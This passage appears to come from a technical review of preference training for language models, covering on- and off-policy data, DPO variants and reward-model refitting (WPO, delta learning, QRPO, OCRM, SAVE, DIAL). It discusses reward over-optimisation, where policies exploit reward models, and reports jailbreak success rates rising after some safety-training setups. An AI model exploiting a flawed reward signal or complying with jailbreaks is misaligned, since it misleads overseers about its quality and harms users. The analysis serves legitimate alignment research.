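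To separate these properties from authorship, they trained Zephyr on pairs written by Llama 3 8B Instruct. These responses are off-policy for Zephyr and better than UltraFeedback's. GPT-4 preferred them to UltraFeedback's chosen responses 59% of the time, after a correction for length. But they are less diverse, meaning that Zephyr assigns similar log probabilities to the two responses in a pair. This measure is closer to contrast within a pair than to variety across the dataset. Training on Llama 3's pairs raised the untrained Zephyr's score by 5.4 points, about the same as training on its own samples and less than half the gain from UltraFeedback. After a first round on UltraFeedback, a second round on Llama 3's responses added 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 for more UltraFeedback and 12.5 for Zephyr's own samples.

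The better responses helped more at the later stage, though the policy's own responses helped most. That last advantage appears only after correcting for length, as the uncorrected win rates were nearly identical, at 37.0 with Llama 3's responses and 36.9 with Zephyr's own. Length may also explain part of Zephyr's large first gain. Its average answer length rose from 824 to 1,903 after the off-policy round, but only to 1,278 after the on-policy one. Before training, it answered one fill-in-the-blank prompt with just the word "Red".

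### Testing for the stage

The researchers' test for the stage is simple. For each prompt, take two responses from the policy and two from the off-policy dataset, and have the preference model judge all four cross-comparisons. If the policy's responses win more than half, the policy is in the fine-tuning stage and should train on its own samples. Otherwise it should train on the dataset. They used 2,000 prompts, which cost about 3% as much as one epoch of DPO. (One caption defines the score as the dataset's share of wins, but only the policy's share fits the threshold and the results.)

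The justification relies on an ideal text distribution, in which a response's probability is proportional to $e^{r(x,y)}$. The policy's closeness to that distribution can be measured by how often its probabilities rank pairs of responses the way the preference model does. In the cross-comparisons, the policy (Llama 3, Zephyr or Phi-2) assigned its own response a higher probability than the dataset's in 84% to 97% of cases. The two rankings therefore agree in roughly the cases where the preference model prefers the policy's response, so counting those cases is enough to estimate how close the policy is to the ideal distribution.

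The test picks the better data in 14 of the 15 rows. It fails for Zephyr after an on-policy round, where the score of 0.58 indicated on-policy data but UltraFeedback helped more. The researchers attribute this to the lower quality of Zephyr's samples, which won only 46% of length-controlled comparisons against UltraFeedback's responses. The pattern mostly held with another preference-training loss, SLiC-HF, although Llama 3's score fell from 28.9 to 12.7 when an on-policy round followed an off-policy one.

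The test doesn't measure diversity. It only shows whose responses the reward model prefers, so in practice, following it means training on whichever source scores higher. That rule doesn't fit well with the results for Llama 3's responses, because the untrained Zephyr learned less from them than from the lower-quality UltraFeedback pairs. The researchers also say that one policy can be in both stages at once, given two different datasets or preference models. The idea is probably best used as a rule of thumb for when outside data are worth trying.

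### Reweighting pairs and adding a stronger model's response

WPO is an attempt to keep outside data while limiting the damage from distribution shift. Zhou and colleagues derive it from a thought experiment. Sample pairs of responses from the current policy, keep a pair only if it happens to appear in the preference dataset, and train on what is left. A pair would then turn up in proportion to the product of its two probabilities under the policy. WPO's two weights reproduce that product, with the consistency weight standing in for the raw probability:

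$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{WPO}} = -\,w(x,y_c)\,w(x,y_r)\,\log \sigma(h)$$

Here $h$ is the same quantity as in DPO. Training treats the weights as constants when it computes the gradient, because otherwise the policy could lower the loss by making both responses improbable. If the policy's own responses each have a weight of 0.9 and another model's each have 0.6, a pair has a weight of 0.81 when both responses are on-policy, 0.54 when one is, and 0.36 when neither is.

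The hybrid recipe adds better responses from another model to the policy's own. For each UltraFeedback prompt, Zhou and colleagues sampled five responses from the starting policy and one from GPT-4-turbo, then had GPT-4-turbo score all six. A response scoring 5 or 6 became the chosen one, and a random response scoring at least one point lower became the rejected one. They dropped prompts with no such pair, except in one version, where they used UltraFeedback's original pairs for those prompts. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, averaged over five runs, for two policies from 2024 or earlier.

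| Training | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 26.0 |
| DPO, UltraFeedback pairs | 20.6 | 28.2 |
| WPO, UltraFeedback pairs | 24.4 | 33.8 |
| DPO, hybrid pairs | 37.9 | 44.2 |
| WPO, hybrid pairs | 42.0 | 45.8 |
| WPO, hybrid pairs plus UltraFeedback | 43.1 | 48.6 |

Reweighting adds 4 to 6 points on UltraFeedback pairs. Ackermann and colleagues also found that WPO consistently improved on DPO, though they reject its weights as an off-policy correction. Changing the data has a much larger effect. Plain DPO scores 16 to 17 points higher when trained on the hybrid pairs than on UltraFeedback's.

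That comparison favours the hybrid recipe, though. GPT-4-turbo wrote one of the responses and labelled the pairs, and AlpacaEval 2 uses it as both the opponent and the judge. A policy that picks up GPT-4-turbo's habits may do well there without being much better in general. On MT-bench, where an earlier version of GPT-4 gives answers to 80 questions a score out of 10, switching DPO from UltraFeedback to hybrid pairs lowered Mistral's average from 7.36 to 7.14 and raised Llama 3's from 8.10 to 8.16. Zhou and colleagues consider that average too insensitive to separate methods, so these results don't refute the gain on AlpacaEval 2, but they don't independently support it either.

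They also used WPO to compare purely off-policy, purely on-policy and hybrid data. Hybrid data worked best for both Mistral and Llama 3. Of the other two, Mistral did slightly better with off-policy data and Llama 3 with on-policy data. They attribute this difference to the low quality of Mistral's own samples. These results agree with the Zephyr and Llama 3 results above, but those experiments used much the same starting models, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

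A further test of WPO kept only one of the two weights. Using just the rejected response's weight worked about as well as full WPO, while using just the chosen response's weight usually did worse than plain DPO. The WPO paper concludes that the rejected response should be on-policy and that this matters less for the chosen one. If so, a stronger model could write the chosen responses while the policy writes the rejected ones. The evidence is indirect, since the weights change how much each existing pair counts, not which model wrote it.

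### Learning from two weak responses

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) extends the contrast argument. It argues that a policy can improve by training on two responses that are no better than its own, provided one is better than the other. Supervised fine-tuning on the better response would hurt the policy or leave it unchanged. Preference training can still help because the policy learns from the difference between the responses (the delta), and it can extend that improvement beyond the better response.

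A toy experiment shows the effect. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a model from 2024, wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per response. Supervised fine-tuning on responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs in which a response with three headings was preferred to one with two raised it to 81.1, when nearly every word was a heading. Reversing the preference lowered the average to 1.1, and using pairs with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged.

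Preference training improves quality less easily than it adds headings. Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to prefer its own responses to those of the 3B model, so that no chosen response could exceed its current ability. Its average on eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Reversing the pairs lowered the average to 63.2, and supervised fine-tuning on its own responses lowered it to 62.7. The gain is small, but whether preference training raised or lowered the average depended on which response was preferred.

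The larger test started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 57.2 on eleven benchmarks. The standard Tulu 3 preference data come from a pool of strong models, some with 70 billion parameters or more, and GPT-4o picks the preferred responses for about $10,000. Geng and colleagues instead used responses from two small models from 2024 and always marked the response from the larger of the two as chosen.

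| Pairs used for DPO | Chosen model's own average | Policy's average after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Tulu 3 preference data | – | 63.0 |

The best of the weak datasets matched the expensive one. In a similar test, OLMo 2 7B SFT scored 55.0 when trained on the weak pairs and 54.8 when trained on its standard data.

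"Weak" here refers to averages. Qwen 2.5 3B, for example, scores 63.1 on MATH, twice the policy's 31.2, so some of the policy's improvement at mathematics could be ordinary learning from a better model. GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, is a clearer case. Llama 3.2 3B is slightly worse at it than the policy (75.7 against 76.0), yet pairs built from its responses raised the policy's score to 81.5.

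Geng and colleagues also prove a result for a much simpler learner, a logistic regression classifier. Represent each model as a direction in space, where a model is more accurate if its direction lies closer to the true one. Training a student to prefer teacher $c$'s labels over teacher $r$'s moves it along the difference between their directions:

$$v = \frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert} - \frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert}$$

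A teacher that is 70% accurate has a component of 0.59 along the true direction, and one that is 60% accurate has 0.31. Their difference $v$ has a component of 0.28 along that direction, even though an 80% accurate student would get worse by copying either teacher. The rest of $v$ consists of the teachers' errors. In a high-dimensional space, randomly chosen errors are nearly perpendicular to the student's own, so they do little harm if training stops in time. With these accuracies and more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such teacher pairs improve the student. Language models that learned from similar text probably share many errors, so assuming random errors may be too optimistic for them.

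### Pairs that are too good

If the policy learns from the contrast between chosen and rejected responses, then better responses should help only by increasing that contrast. Geng and colleagues tested this with all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5B to 72B parameters, using GPT-4o to score the responses from 1 to 5. The policy improved more as the average score gap within pairs grew, but the gains levelled off at a gap of about 0.55. The quality of the chosen response mattered mainly when it fell well below the policy's. Once it matched the policy's, further improvement made little difference, which weakens the simple argument that better responses make better training data.

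Training on two of the pairings, 72B over 32B and 72B over 14B, made the policy worse and lowered the probability of both the chosen and the rejected responses. Geng and colleagues suspect that this drop is especially harmful when both responses are much better than the policy's own, because DPO then suppresses good behaviour.

Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, raise the same problem as a general objection to pairs. If both responses are better than what the policy writes, an ideal method would make both more probable, but a pairwise loss pushes one down. Their method, QRPO, scores each response separately. It samples responses from the reference model and finds the fraction $q$ that score no higher than the response in question. It then trains the policy toward

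$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = q - \beta \log \beta - 1$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, a response that beats all the reference samples should become ten times as probable, while a median response should fall to about a fifteenth of its starting probability. A response with a $q$ of about 0.77 should stay equally probable. Two excellent outside responses would both have $q = 1$, so both would become more probable.

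This removes the conflict but doesn't solve the coverage problem. On LeetCode programming problems, QRPO raised the pass rate of Tulu 3 8B SFT from 20.9% to 32.7%, while DPO raised it to 30.2%. The result modestly supports using separate scores, though the comparison doesn't isolate pairs in which both responses beat the policy.

### Learning the source instead of the quality

The main objection to mixing sources is that the policy can satisfy the DPO loss by learning to distinguish the two models' responses. This can happen when a stronger model's response nearly always beats the policy's, because "chosen" then means almost the same as "written by the stronger model".

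A small change in the policy can remove most of the loss. Suppose responses are 300 tokens long, $\beta = 0.1$, and the policy makes each token in the stronger model's style 5% more probable and each token in its own style 5% less probable. Then $h$ is 3 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.05. A general shift in style could do this for every pair at once, leaving little loss from which the policy could learn why one answer was better.

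In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) report safety training results that fit this account. They used supervised fine-tuning on general and safety data to train six policies of 7 or 8 billion parameters, all from 2024 or earlier. They then trained each with DPO on 10,000 safety prompts, changing only where the pairs came from. The table shows the percentage of 100 jailbreak prompts for which GPT-4o gave the policy's answer the worst harmfulness rating.

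| Chosen and rejected responses | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B v0.1 | Mistral 7B v0.3 | Qwen2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both from policy, reward model picks | 10 | 16 | 1 | 3 | 27 | 29 |
| Pool of 11 models, reward model picks | 25 | 30 | 4 | 5 | 30 | 39 |
| Pool of 6 small models, reward model picks | 39 | 26 | 3 | 17 | 45 | 40 |
| Both from dataset, people pick | 22 | 27 | 4 | 25 | 35 | 41 |
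| Larger open model over policy | 47 | 50 | 33 | 62 | 69 | 68 |
| GPT-4o over policy | 53 | 56 | 30 | 52 | 66 | 66 |
| Dataset's chosen response over policy | 51 | 64 | 31 | 56 | 69 | 68 |

The three worst datasets are the ones in which the source alone determines the label. With GPT-4o's responses as chosen and the policy's as rejected, the training loss dropped almost to zero within the first few steps, and a simple linear classifier could separate chosen from rejected nearly perfectly. When both responses came from the policy, the loss fell slowly and the classifier's scores for chosen and rejected responses overlapped. Each policy's average on five general benchmarks stayed within about two points whichever dataset was used. This kind of training barely changes scores on those benchmarks, so they are poor evidence that mixed sources are harmless elsewhere.

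The most informative comparison is between the two rows whose chosen responses came from the dataset, written by other models and picked by people. The attack rate averaged 26% across the six policies when the rejected response also came from the dataset, and 57% when it came from the policy. Off-policy responses as such can't explain that difference.

Another possible explanation is that some of the dataset's responses were less safe than the policy's. Nobody checked for this, and these policies had already had safety training. If the policy refused a harmful request and the dataset's response partly complied, the pair taught the policy to comply. This is less likely with GPT-4o, which presumably refuses most such requests, yet the GPT-4o pairs did about as badly. Learning the source is therefore the better explanation for those pairs, though it is unclear which cues the policy used. In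 separate runs, Wang, Chen and colleagues matched the chosen and rejected responses for length, removed formatting artefacts, and matched the responses for relevance. The attack rate for Llama 2 started at 51% and ended at 49%, 60% and 53%, respectively.

The advantage of purely self-generated pairs over the pool of 11 models is less certain. On a cruder measure, which looks for refusal phrases, training with the pool led to a lower attack rate for five policies and the same rate for the sixth.

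Delta learning partly answers the objection. Its labels also depend only on the source, because the larger model's response is always the chosen one, but the policy still improved on tests of knowledge and mathematics. When Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel the pairs, it agreed with only 80.5% of the original labels, so the source no longer fully determined the label. The policy's average score was then 62.9, compared with 63.4 before. If learning the source had been the main problem, relabelling should have helped. The headings experiment is still a reason for caution, because it shows how far DPO can exaggerate a superficial difference when the pairs differ in nothing else.

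These results may differ because of who wrote the rejected response. In delta learning's main recipe, other models write both responses, so a policy that learns to tell the sources apart learns to prefer a better small model's habits to a worse one's. When the rejected response always comes from the policy, learning to tell the sources apart moves the policy away from whatever it does, including its refusals. The advice to use on-policy rejected responses is therefore useful when a judge has found something wrong with the response, but rejecting a response only because the policy wrote it could be harmful.

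A hybrid pool avoids fixed labels because the policy's own response can still be chosen. Whether that happens often enough depends on the reward model. One can check by counting how often each source supplies the chosen response, or by training the same kind of linear classifier on the finished pairs. Across the six policies, attack rates were lowest when the classifier did moderately well. When it did badly, the two responses in each pair probably differed too little for the policy to learn from them.

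## The case for fitting the reward model to the policy

So far the argument has been about which responses to score, with the reward model as a fixed measuring instrument. Another group of researchers doubts that a fixed reward model can do the job. In their view, a reward model is reliable only for responses like those in its training pairs, and preference training moves the policy away from those responses. They would therefore keep changing the reward model so that it stays accurate for whatever the policy now writes. (The advice from Malik and colleagues to match base models, in contrast, concerns a reward model that stays frozen.)

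Ackermann and colleagues want to fix over-optimisation, in which the reward model's scores keep rising during training while quality, as people would judge it, levels off or falls. They attribute this to distribution shift.

### Fitting a straight line to a curve

Suppose the quality of a response depends only on its length, which ranges from 1 to 5, and medium length is best. The reward model can only fit a straight line.

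| Length | True reward | Line fitted on lengths 1 to 3 | Line fitted on lengths 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Each line matches the true reward exactly at the lengths it was fitted to. But the first line predicts a reward of 5 at length 5, where the true reward is 1, and the second has the opposite slope.

A policy that trains on the first line initially writes lengths 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.33, 0.33 and 0.32, and lengths 4 and 5 with probability 0.01 each. We get the best policy for the RLHF goal by multiplying each starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaling, as in the derivation of DPO. A smaller $\beta$ means a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

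| $\beta$ | Average predicted reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 2.04 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 2.46 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 2.94 | 2.34 |
| 0.5 | 4.12 | 1.77 |
| 0.2 | 4.99 | 1.01 |

A little optimisation helps, because longer responses are better at first. With more optimisation, the predicted reward keeps rising while the true reward falls below its starting value. The penalty limits this damage but also limits the gain, so no value of $\beta$ raises the average true reward above about 2.35, although a policy that always wrote responses of length 3 would get 3.

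### Why more data doesn't fix it

The starting policy occasionally writes responses of length 4 or 5, so a large enough dataset will contain many of them. The reward model still doesn't learn from them that long responses are bad, because only about 4% of pairs include one. With unlimited pairs from the starting policy, the slope that minimizes the Bradley-Terry loss is about 0.77. At that slope, the model gives length 5 an 82% chance of beating length 3, when the true chance is 12%.

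Ackermann and colleagues make this argument in general form. Write $\mathcal{L}_{\pi}(r)$ for the expected Bradley-Terry loss of a reward model $r$ on pairs that policy $\pi$ writes. Let $r_1$ be the reward model with the lowest possible loss on pairs from the starting policy $\pi_1$, and $r_i$ the one with the lowest loss on pairs from the current policy $\pi_i$. Then by definition

$$\mathcal{L}_{\pi_i}(r_1) \geq \mathcal{L}_{\pi_i}(r_i)$$

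More data from $\pi_1$ cannot close this gap, because it brings the trained reward model closer to $r_1$. The policy then follows a wrong gradient even with unlimited preference data and training.

The argument relies on misspecification, meaning that no setting of the reward model's parameters reproduces the true preferences. With unlimited data, a reward model that could bend at length 3 would get every length right, and the gap would be zero. Ackermann and colleagues assume that human preferences are too complex for any reward model to represent exactly. That seems safe, but it doesn't establish how large the gap is for a reward model with billions of parameters. A flexible reward model can also misjudge long responses because a finite dataset has few of them. The errors look the same, but the remedy for scarce data is to label more responses like those the policy now produces.

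### Reweighting the old labels

For misspecification, there is a remedy that needs no new labels: importance weighting, the correction that Ackermann and colleagues found missing from WPO. Since a pair contains two responses, its weight is a product of two ratios:

$$w = \frac{\pi_i(y_c \mid x)\,\pi_i(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_1(y_c \mid x)\,\pi_1(y_r \mid x)}$$

The chance that a judge prefers one response to the other doesn't depend on where they came from, so it cancels. In the toy case, training with $\beta = 0.5$ reached a policy that writes responses of length 5 more than half the time. Reweighting the original pairs for this policy changes the best slope from 0.77 to about −0.72. The original data already contained the useful labels, but the unweighted loss gave them too little influence.

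This weighting increases variance. Each length-5 response now has a weight of about 55. Only 2% of the original pairs compare one with a shorter response, but those pairs carry half of the total weight, so a few unlucky labels among them could change the slope. The problem is much worse with real text. If a pair contains two 50-token responses and the current policy makes every token 10% more probable, the pair's weight is $1.1^{100}$, or about 14,000. Ackermann and colleagues prove an error bound for their method that is proportional to the largest weight and roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of pairs, so offsetting a tenfold increase in the largest weight takes about a hundred times as many pairs.

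They use two standard methods to control the variance. One raises every weight to a small power $\eta$, which flattens the differences. The other divides by a mixture of the two policies' probabilities instead of the old policy's alone, which caps the weight at 10 with their setting. Both reintroduce some bias.

Retraining the reward model after every policy update would cost too much, so their method, Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling (OCRM), works in rounds:

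1. Train a reward model on pairs from the supervised fine-tuned model.
2. Run PPO for 100,000 samples.
3. Compute the weights for the current policy and retrain the reward model on the same pairs.
4. Make the current policy the new reference model, so that the penalty keeps the next policy close to where the new reward model should be accurate.
5. Reset PPO's estimate of expected reward and repeat.

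### What OCRM's experiments show

The first test closely resembles the toy case. The policy chose points on a plane, the true reward was a bumpy surface, and the reward model was a network with four hidden units, too small to fit the surface. Ackermann and colleagues did not flatten the weights. Ordinary PPO improved and then got worse, while three rounds of OCRM came close to the best possible policy.

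The language-model experiments required labels for hundreds of thousands of pairs, so they used a larger "gold" reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, in place of people. Smaller reward models were trained to imitate it. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and answering short chatbot requests. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the gold model preferred the policy's response to the dataset's reference response. All the policies date from 2024 or earlier.

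| Policy and task | DPO | PPO | OCRM, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 43.7 | 62.9 | 73.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 76.1 | 80.5 | 89.6 |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 64.8 | 47.3 | 75.4 |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 70.3 | 64.9 | 79.8 |
| Pythia 1B, chatbot | 12.4 | 21.3 | 24.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chatbot | 67.6 | 66.1 | 69.5 |

The 6.9B policy used GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares each response with others to the same prompt. OCRM does best in every row, leading the better of DPO and PPO by 9 to 11 points on summaries and 2 to 3 points on chatbot requests. Only the first row is an average over several runs. In a separate test, GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as both labeller and judge, and the win rate was 57.0% with PPO and 70.4% with OCRM. Retraining the reward model adds only about 19% to the training time.

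It's less clear that the reweighting deserves the credit. On one run with Pythia 1B, Ackermann and colleagues added parts of the method separately:

| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6 |
| PPO with resets | 60.0 |
| PPO with the moving reference model | 67.5 |
| Full method, three rounds | 71.7 |

Moving the reference model while keeping the original reward model produced 7.9 points of the 12.1-point gain. That leaves 4.2 points for the new reward models, but PPO's score varied between runs with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. Weakening the penalty in ordinary PPO also helped, but less than the full method did.

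Even those 4.2 points may not come from the weights. The language model experiments used an exponent of $\eta = 0.001$, which flattens the weights almost completely. A raw weight of 14,000 becomes 1.01, and a raw weight of $10^{-100}$ becomes 0.79. Ackermann and colleagues describe this setting as close to averaging the ratio over tokens, but averaging over their 106-token chatbot responses would take an exponent near 0.01. They also tried larger exponents in a two-round test where PPO scored 64.4%. Their method's win rate was 74.3% at 0.001, 70.0% at 0.003, 74.3% at 0.01 and 72.2% at 0.03, so stronger weighting brought no clear benefit.

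The paper doesn't report the obvious control, which is to retrain the reward model with equal weights. A second reward model trained on the same pairs will make somewhat different mistakes from the first, and the policy will not yet have learned to exploit them, which alone could account for some of the gain. The theory and the small experiment give good reason to use importance weighting when the weights are manageable. The language model results support updating the reward model and the reference model together, but they don't establish that the weights cause the improvement.

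OCRM also requires the probability of each old response under the model that wrote it. Developers can compute this for pairs they collected themselves, but often can't for a public dataset with responses from many models.

### When no single score will do

The toy reward model failed because it could only fit a straight line. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) argues that there is a more basic reason why the best-fitting reward model depends on the policy that generated its training pairs. A reward model gives each response one score, as the Elo system gives each chess player a rating. The score summarises how the response fares against the others in the data, so changing those other responses can change the score.

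If preferences followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, a flexible enough reward model would find the same score gaps whoever wrote the responses. But preferences pooled over many people can break the formula. Suppose a third of judges rank three responses C, B, A from best to worst, a third rank them B, A, C, and a third A, C, B. Every judge is consistent, yet two thirds prefer B to A, two thirds prefer C to B, and two thirds prefer A to C. No set of scores can express that cycle. The reward model has to compromise, and the policy's habits determine the compromise:

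| Policy's probabilities for A, B, C | Best score for A | Best score for B | Best score for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0 | +0.27 | −0.27 |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | −0.27 | 0 | +0.27 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | +0.27 | −0.27 | 0 |

The response that beats the policy's most likely one always gets the top score. This is a problem for refitting the reward model to each new policy, because a policy that followed these scores would cycle from A to B to C and back to A, even if the reward model fit perfectly at every stage.

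A pairwise preference model avoids this. It takes both responses together and estimates the probability that a judge would prefer the first. The correct probability for B over A is two thirds, however rarely the policy generates either response, as long as the pair appears in the data. Munos and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Here, that policy generates each response a third of the time. They add that if the three groups of judges differ slightly in size, the equilibrium shifts slightly, whereas the policy with the highest reward can switch from always generating one response to always generating another.

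The claim about training data holds for an ideal preference model. Munos and colleagues acknowledge that an approximate model, or one trained on finite data, may still depend on where its data came from. In the toy case, for example, a preference model that can only use the difference in length between two responses is equivalent to the straight line, and goes wrong at length 5 in the same way. Comparing responses in pairs removes the error that comes from forcing preferences into single scores, but not errors from limited capacity or scarce data.

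Their experiments don't measure how large either kind of error is. On the Reddit summarising task, PaLM 2, a language model used as the judge, chose summaries from their best policy over those from an ordinary RLHF policy 60% of the time. They warn that this isn't a fair comparison, since the two policies were trained with different models of preference.

### How SAVE lets a reward model label its own data

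Fresh human labels on the policy's latest responses would address both scarce data and distribution shift, but they are expensive to collect. In *The Flip Side of RLHF*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose SAVE, which instead updates the reward model during reinforcement learning with labels derived from the model's own scores.

The reward model gets a second output, the value head, which reads only the prompt and predicts the average score of the policy's responses to it. This prediction serves as an anchor: a response that scores above it counts as good and one that scores below it as bad. Before reinforcement learning starts, the researchers train the value head on the scores of 16 sampled responses per prompt. Each training step then goes as follows:

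1. The policy writes 16 responses to each prompt.
2. The reward model scores them, and SAVE subtracts the anchor from each score.
3. SAVE drops responses too close to the anchor. With the standard settings, a response must at first differ from it by at least 1.10. That threshold falls to zero by the halfway point of training.
4. The remaining responses form a good group and a bad group. If either is empty, the prompt contributes nothing to the reward model's update.
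5. The reward model updates to push the good group above the anchor and the bad group below it. The value head then adjusts to the new average score.
6. The updated reward model scores the same responses again, and the policy trains on the new scores.

If the good group contains only one response, its part of the loss is the Bradley-Terry loss between that response and the anchor. With several good responses, the loss also pulls their scores together. This matters when the policy gives the same answer in different words. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asks for the topic of a passage, and the policy answers "Color cinematography" and "Color motion-picture photography". Both are correct, and SAVE puts both in the good group, with scores of 7.47 and 7.72 and an anchor of 5.38. Pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest, as the usual DPO recipe does, would teach the reward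 model that one of them is wrong.

The starting reward model was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B (2025), and the policies were Qwen2.5-3B (2024) and Qwen3-4B (2025). The table gives the reward model's average accuracy on six benchmarks.

| Reward model training | With Qwen2.5-3B as policy | With Qwen3-4B as policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.0 | 76.0 |
| More training on fixed pairs | 76.4 | 76.4 |
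| Highest against lowest response | 76.0 | 76.1 |
| SAVE, policy frozen | 76.4 | 76.5 |
| SAVE | 76.7 | 77.3 |
| Group's actual average as the anchor | 69.0 | 68.6 |

The extra training on fixed pairs involved no policy, so it has a single result. SAVE's best gain is 1.3 points, or 0.9 points over more training on fixed pairs. For distribution shift, the relevant comparison is with a frozen policy, because it shows what the policy's changing responses add. They add 0.3 points with one policy and 0.8 with the other. Most of the 0.8 comes from JudgeBench, where accuracy is 71.4%, compared with 68.3% with a frozen policy. The reported scores are consistent with a test of 350 questions, so the difference would be 11 questions. With other reinforcement learning algorithms, the Qwen3-4B result was 76.8 or 76.5. The gains are consistent in direction but small, so more runs would be useful.

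SAVE also seems to produce better policies. In these scores for Qwen3-4B, AlpacaEval 2 compares the policy with GPT-5.2, and GPT-4.1-mini is the judge on both tests.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard v2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.01 | 31.9 |
| GRPO, original reward model | 51.68 | 30.2 |
| GRPO with SAVE | 53.28 | 33.5 |
| GRPO from the start, reward model already improved by SAVE | 54.24 | 33.9 |

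AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, so chance can move a score by a point or two, and the difference between 54.24 and 51.68 is suggestive but not decisive. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult real-world instructions, training with the original reward model made the policy worse, which is consistent with over-optimisation.

In the last row, a new policy did slightly better with the finished reward model than the policy that trained alongside the reward model as it changed. This is some evidence against the idea that a reward model must track its policy, because if close tracking were the main benefit, the policy that trained alongside it should have done best. The result suggests that SAVE improved the reward model more generally.

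### What can it learn from its own labels?

SAVE's labels contain no new information about what people want. If the reward model overrates a response, SAVE puts it in the good group, and the update raises its score further.

In the toy case, self-labelling makes things worse. Suppose the reward model learned on lengths 1 to 3 and the policy now writes lengths 3, 4 and 5 equally often. The line gives them scores of 3, 4 and 5, so the anchor settles at 4. Self-labelling then treats length 5 as good and length 3 as bad, which is the reverse of the truth. The update therefore makes the line steeper. Importance weighting can reverse the slope because the old data contain real judgements about long responses, whereas SAVE has only its initial slope to work from.

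Self-labelling can still help when the reward model's errors are more like noise than bias. For example, a reward model might order responses correctly 90% of the time when their scores are far apart and 60% when they are close. Training it on the pairs with widely separated scores gives it labels that are more accurate than its average judgement, and what it learns may carry over to the close pairs. This is presumably why SAVE starts with a strict filter. Bringing the scores of equally good answers closer together could also make the model somewhat less sensitive to wording.

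The balance between these effects seems delicate. SAVE's baseline, which used the group's average score as the anchor, lost about 7 points. Wang, Wu and colleagues take this to show that a learned anchor is essential. A likely reason for the loss is that some responses always score above their group's average and others below it, so even equally good answers get split into good and bad. A learned anchor can be lower than every score in the group, as it was in the cinematography example.

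Ackermann and colleagues tested a different kind of self-labelling, called RLP-SPG, as a baseline. It samples ten responses from the policy and groups those with the same meaning. If the largest group has at least four members, it picks the chosen response from that group and the rejected one from another, on the assumption that the policy's most common answer is its best. Retraining the reward model on these pairs gave worse results than ordinary PPO in three of four settings. (They had to write their own implementation.)

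Wang, Wu and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect useful data from SAVE. They prove that the policy's update moves it towards responses on which the reward model's training loss is higher, so training the policy also finds hard examples for the reward model. But the proof assumes that optimisation increases the reward model's squared error on the policy's responses, which is close to assuming over-optimisation. Also, a response that the reward model misjudges is useful only if something supplies the right label.

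### Making old and new responses look alike

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) also adapts a reward model to new responses without new labels, but it keeps training on the original human labels. The method, DIAL, uses labelled pairs from one source and unlabelled responses from another. In addition to the usual reward output, the model has a critic that is trained to identify each response's source from the model's internal representation of it. The rest of the model learns representations that make the sources hard to distinguish, while the reward output continues to train on the labelled pairs. If old and new responses have similar representations, what the model learns about good and bad responses from the old source should also apply to the new one.

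The critic estimates the Wasserstein distance $W_1$, the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. Wu and Choudhury derive a bound from it:

$$\text{error on new responses} \leq \text{error on old responses} + \tfrac{K}{2}\,W_1$$

Here $K$ limits how quickly the reward can change between similar responses. DIAL tries to reduce both terms on the right.

But matching the distributions doesn't guarantee matching the right responses. In the toy case, the labelled responses have lengths 1 to 3 and the new ones have lengths 3 to 5. DIAL could make the two sets indistinguishable by representing length 5 like length 1 and length 4 like length 2, which gives every length its true reward. It could also represent 5 like 2 and 4 like 1, which wrongly ranks length 5 above length 4. Both matchings are consistent with the unlabelled responses. Length 3 gets the highest reward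 either way, because it appears in both sets and has real labels, so DIAL does better here than self-labelling. Wu and Choudhury acknowledge the risk and give an example in which the model matches fruit with vegetables and learns a rule that fails on the new task.

Most of the experiments with DIAL concern other kinds of shift, such as from English to Korean. In one, a reward model trained on short fragments of student arguments had a rank correlation of 0.51 with human scores for full essays. DIAL raised the correlation to 0.56, while training on labelled essays gave 0.86.

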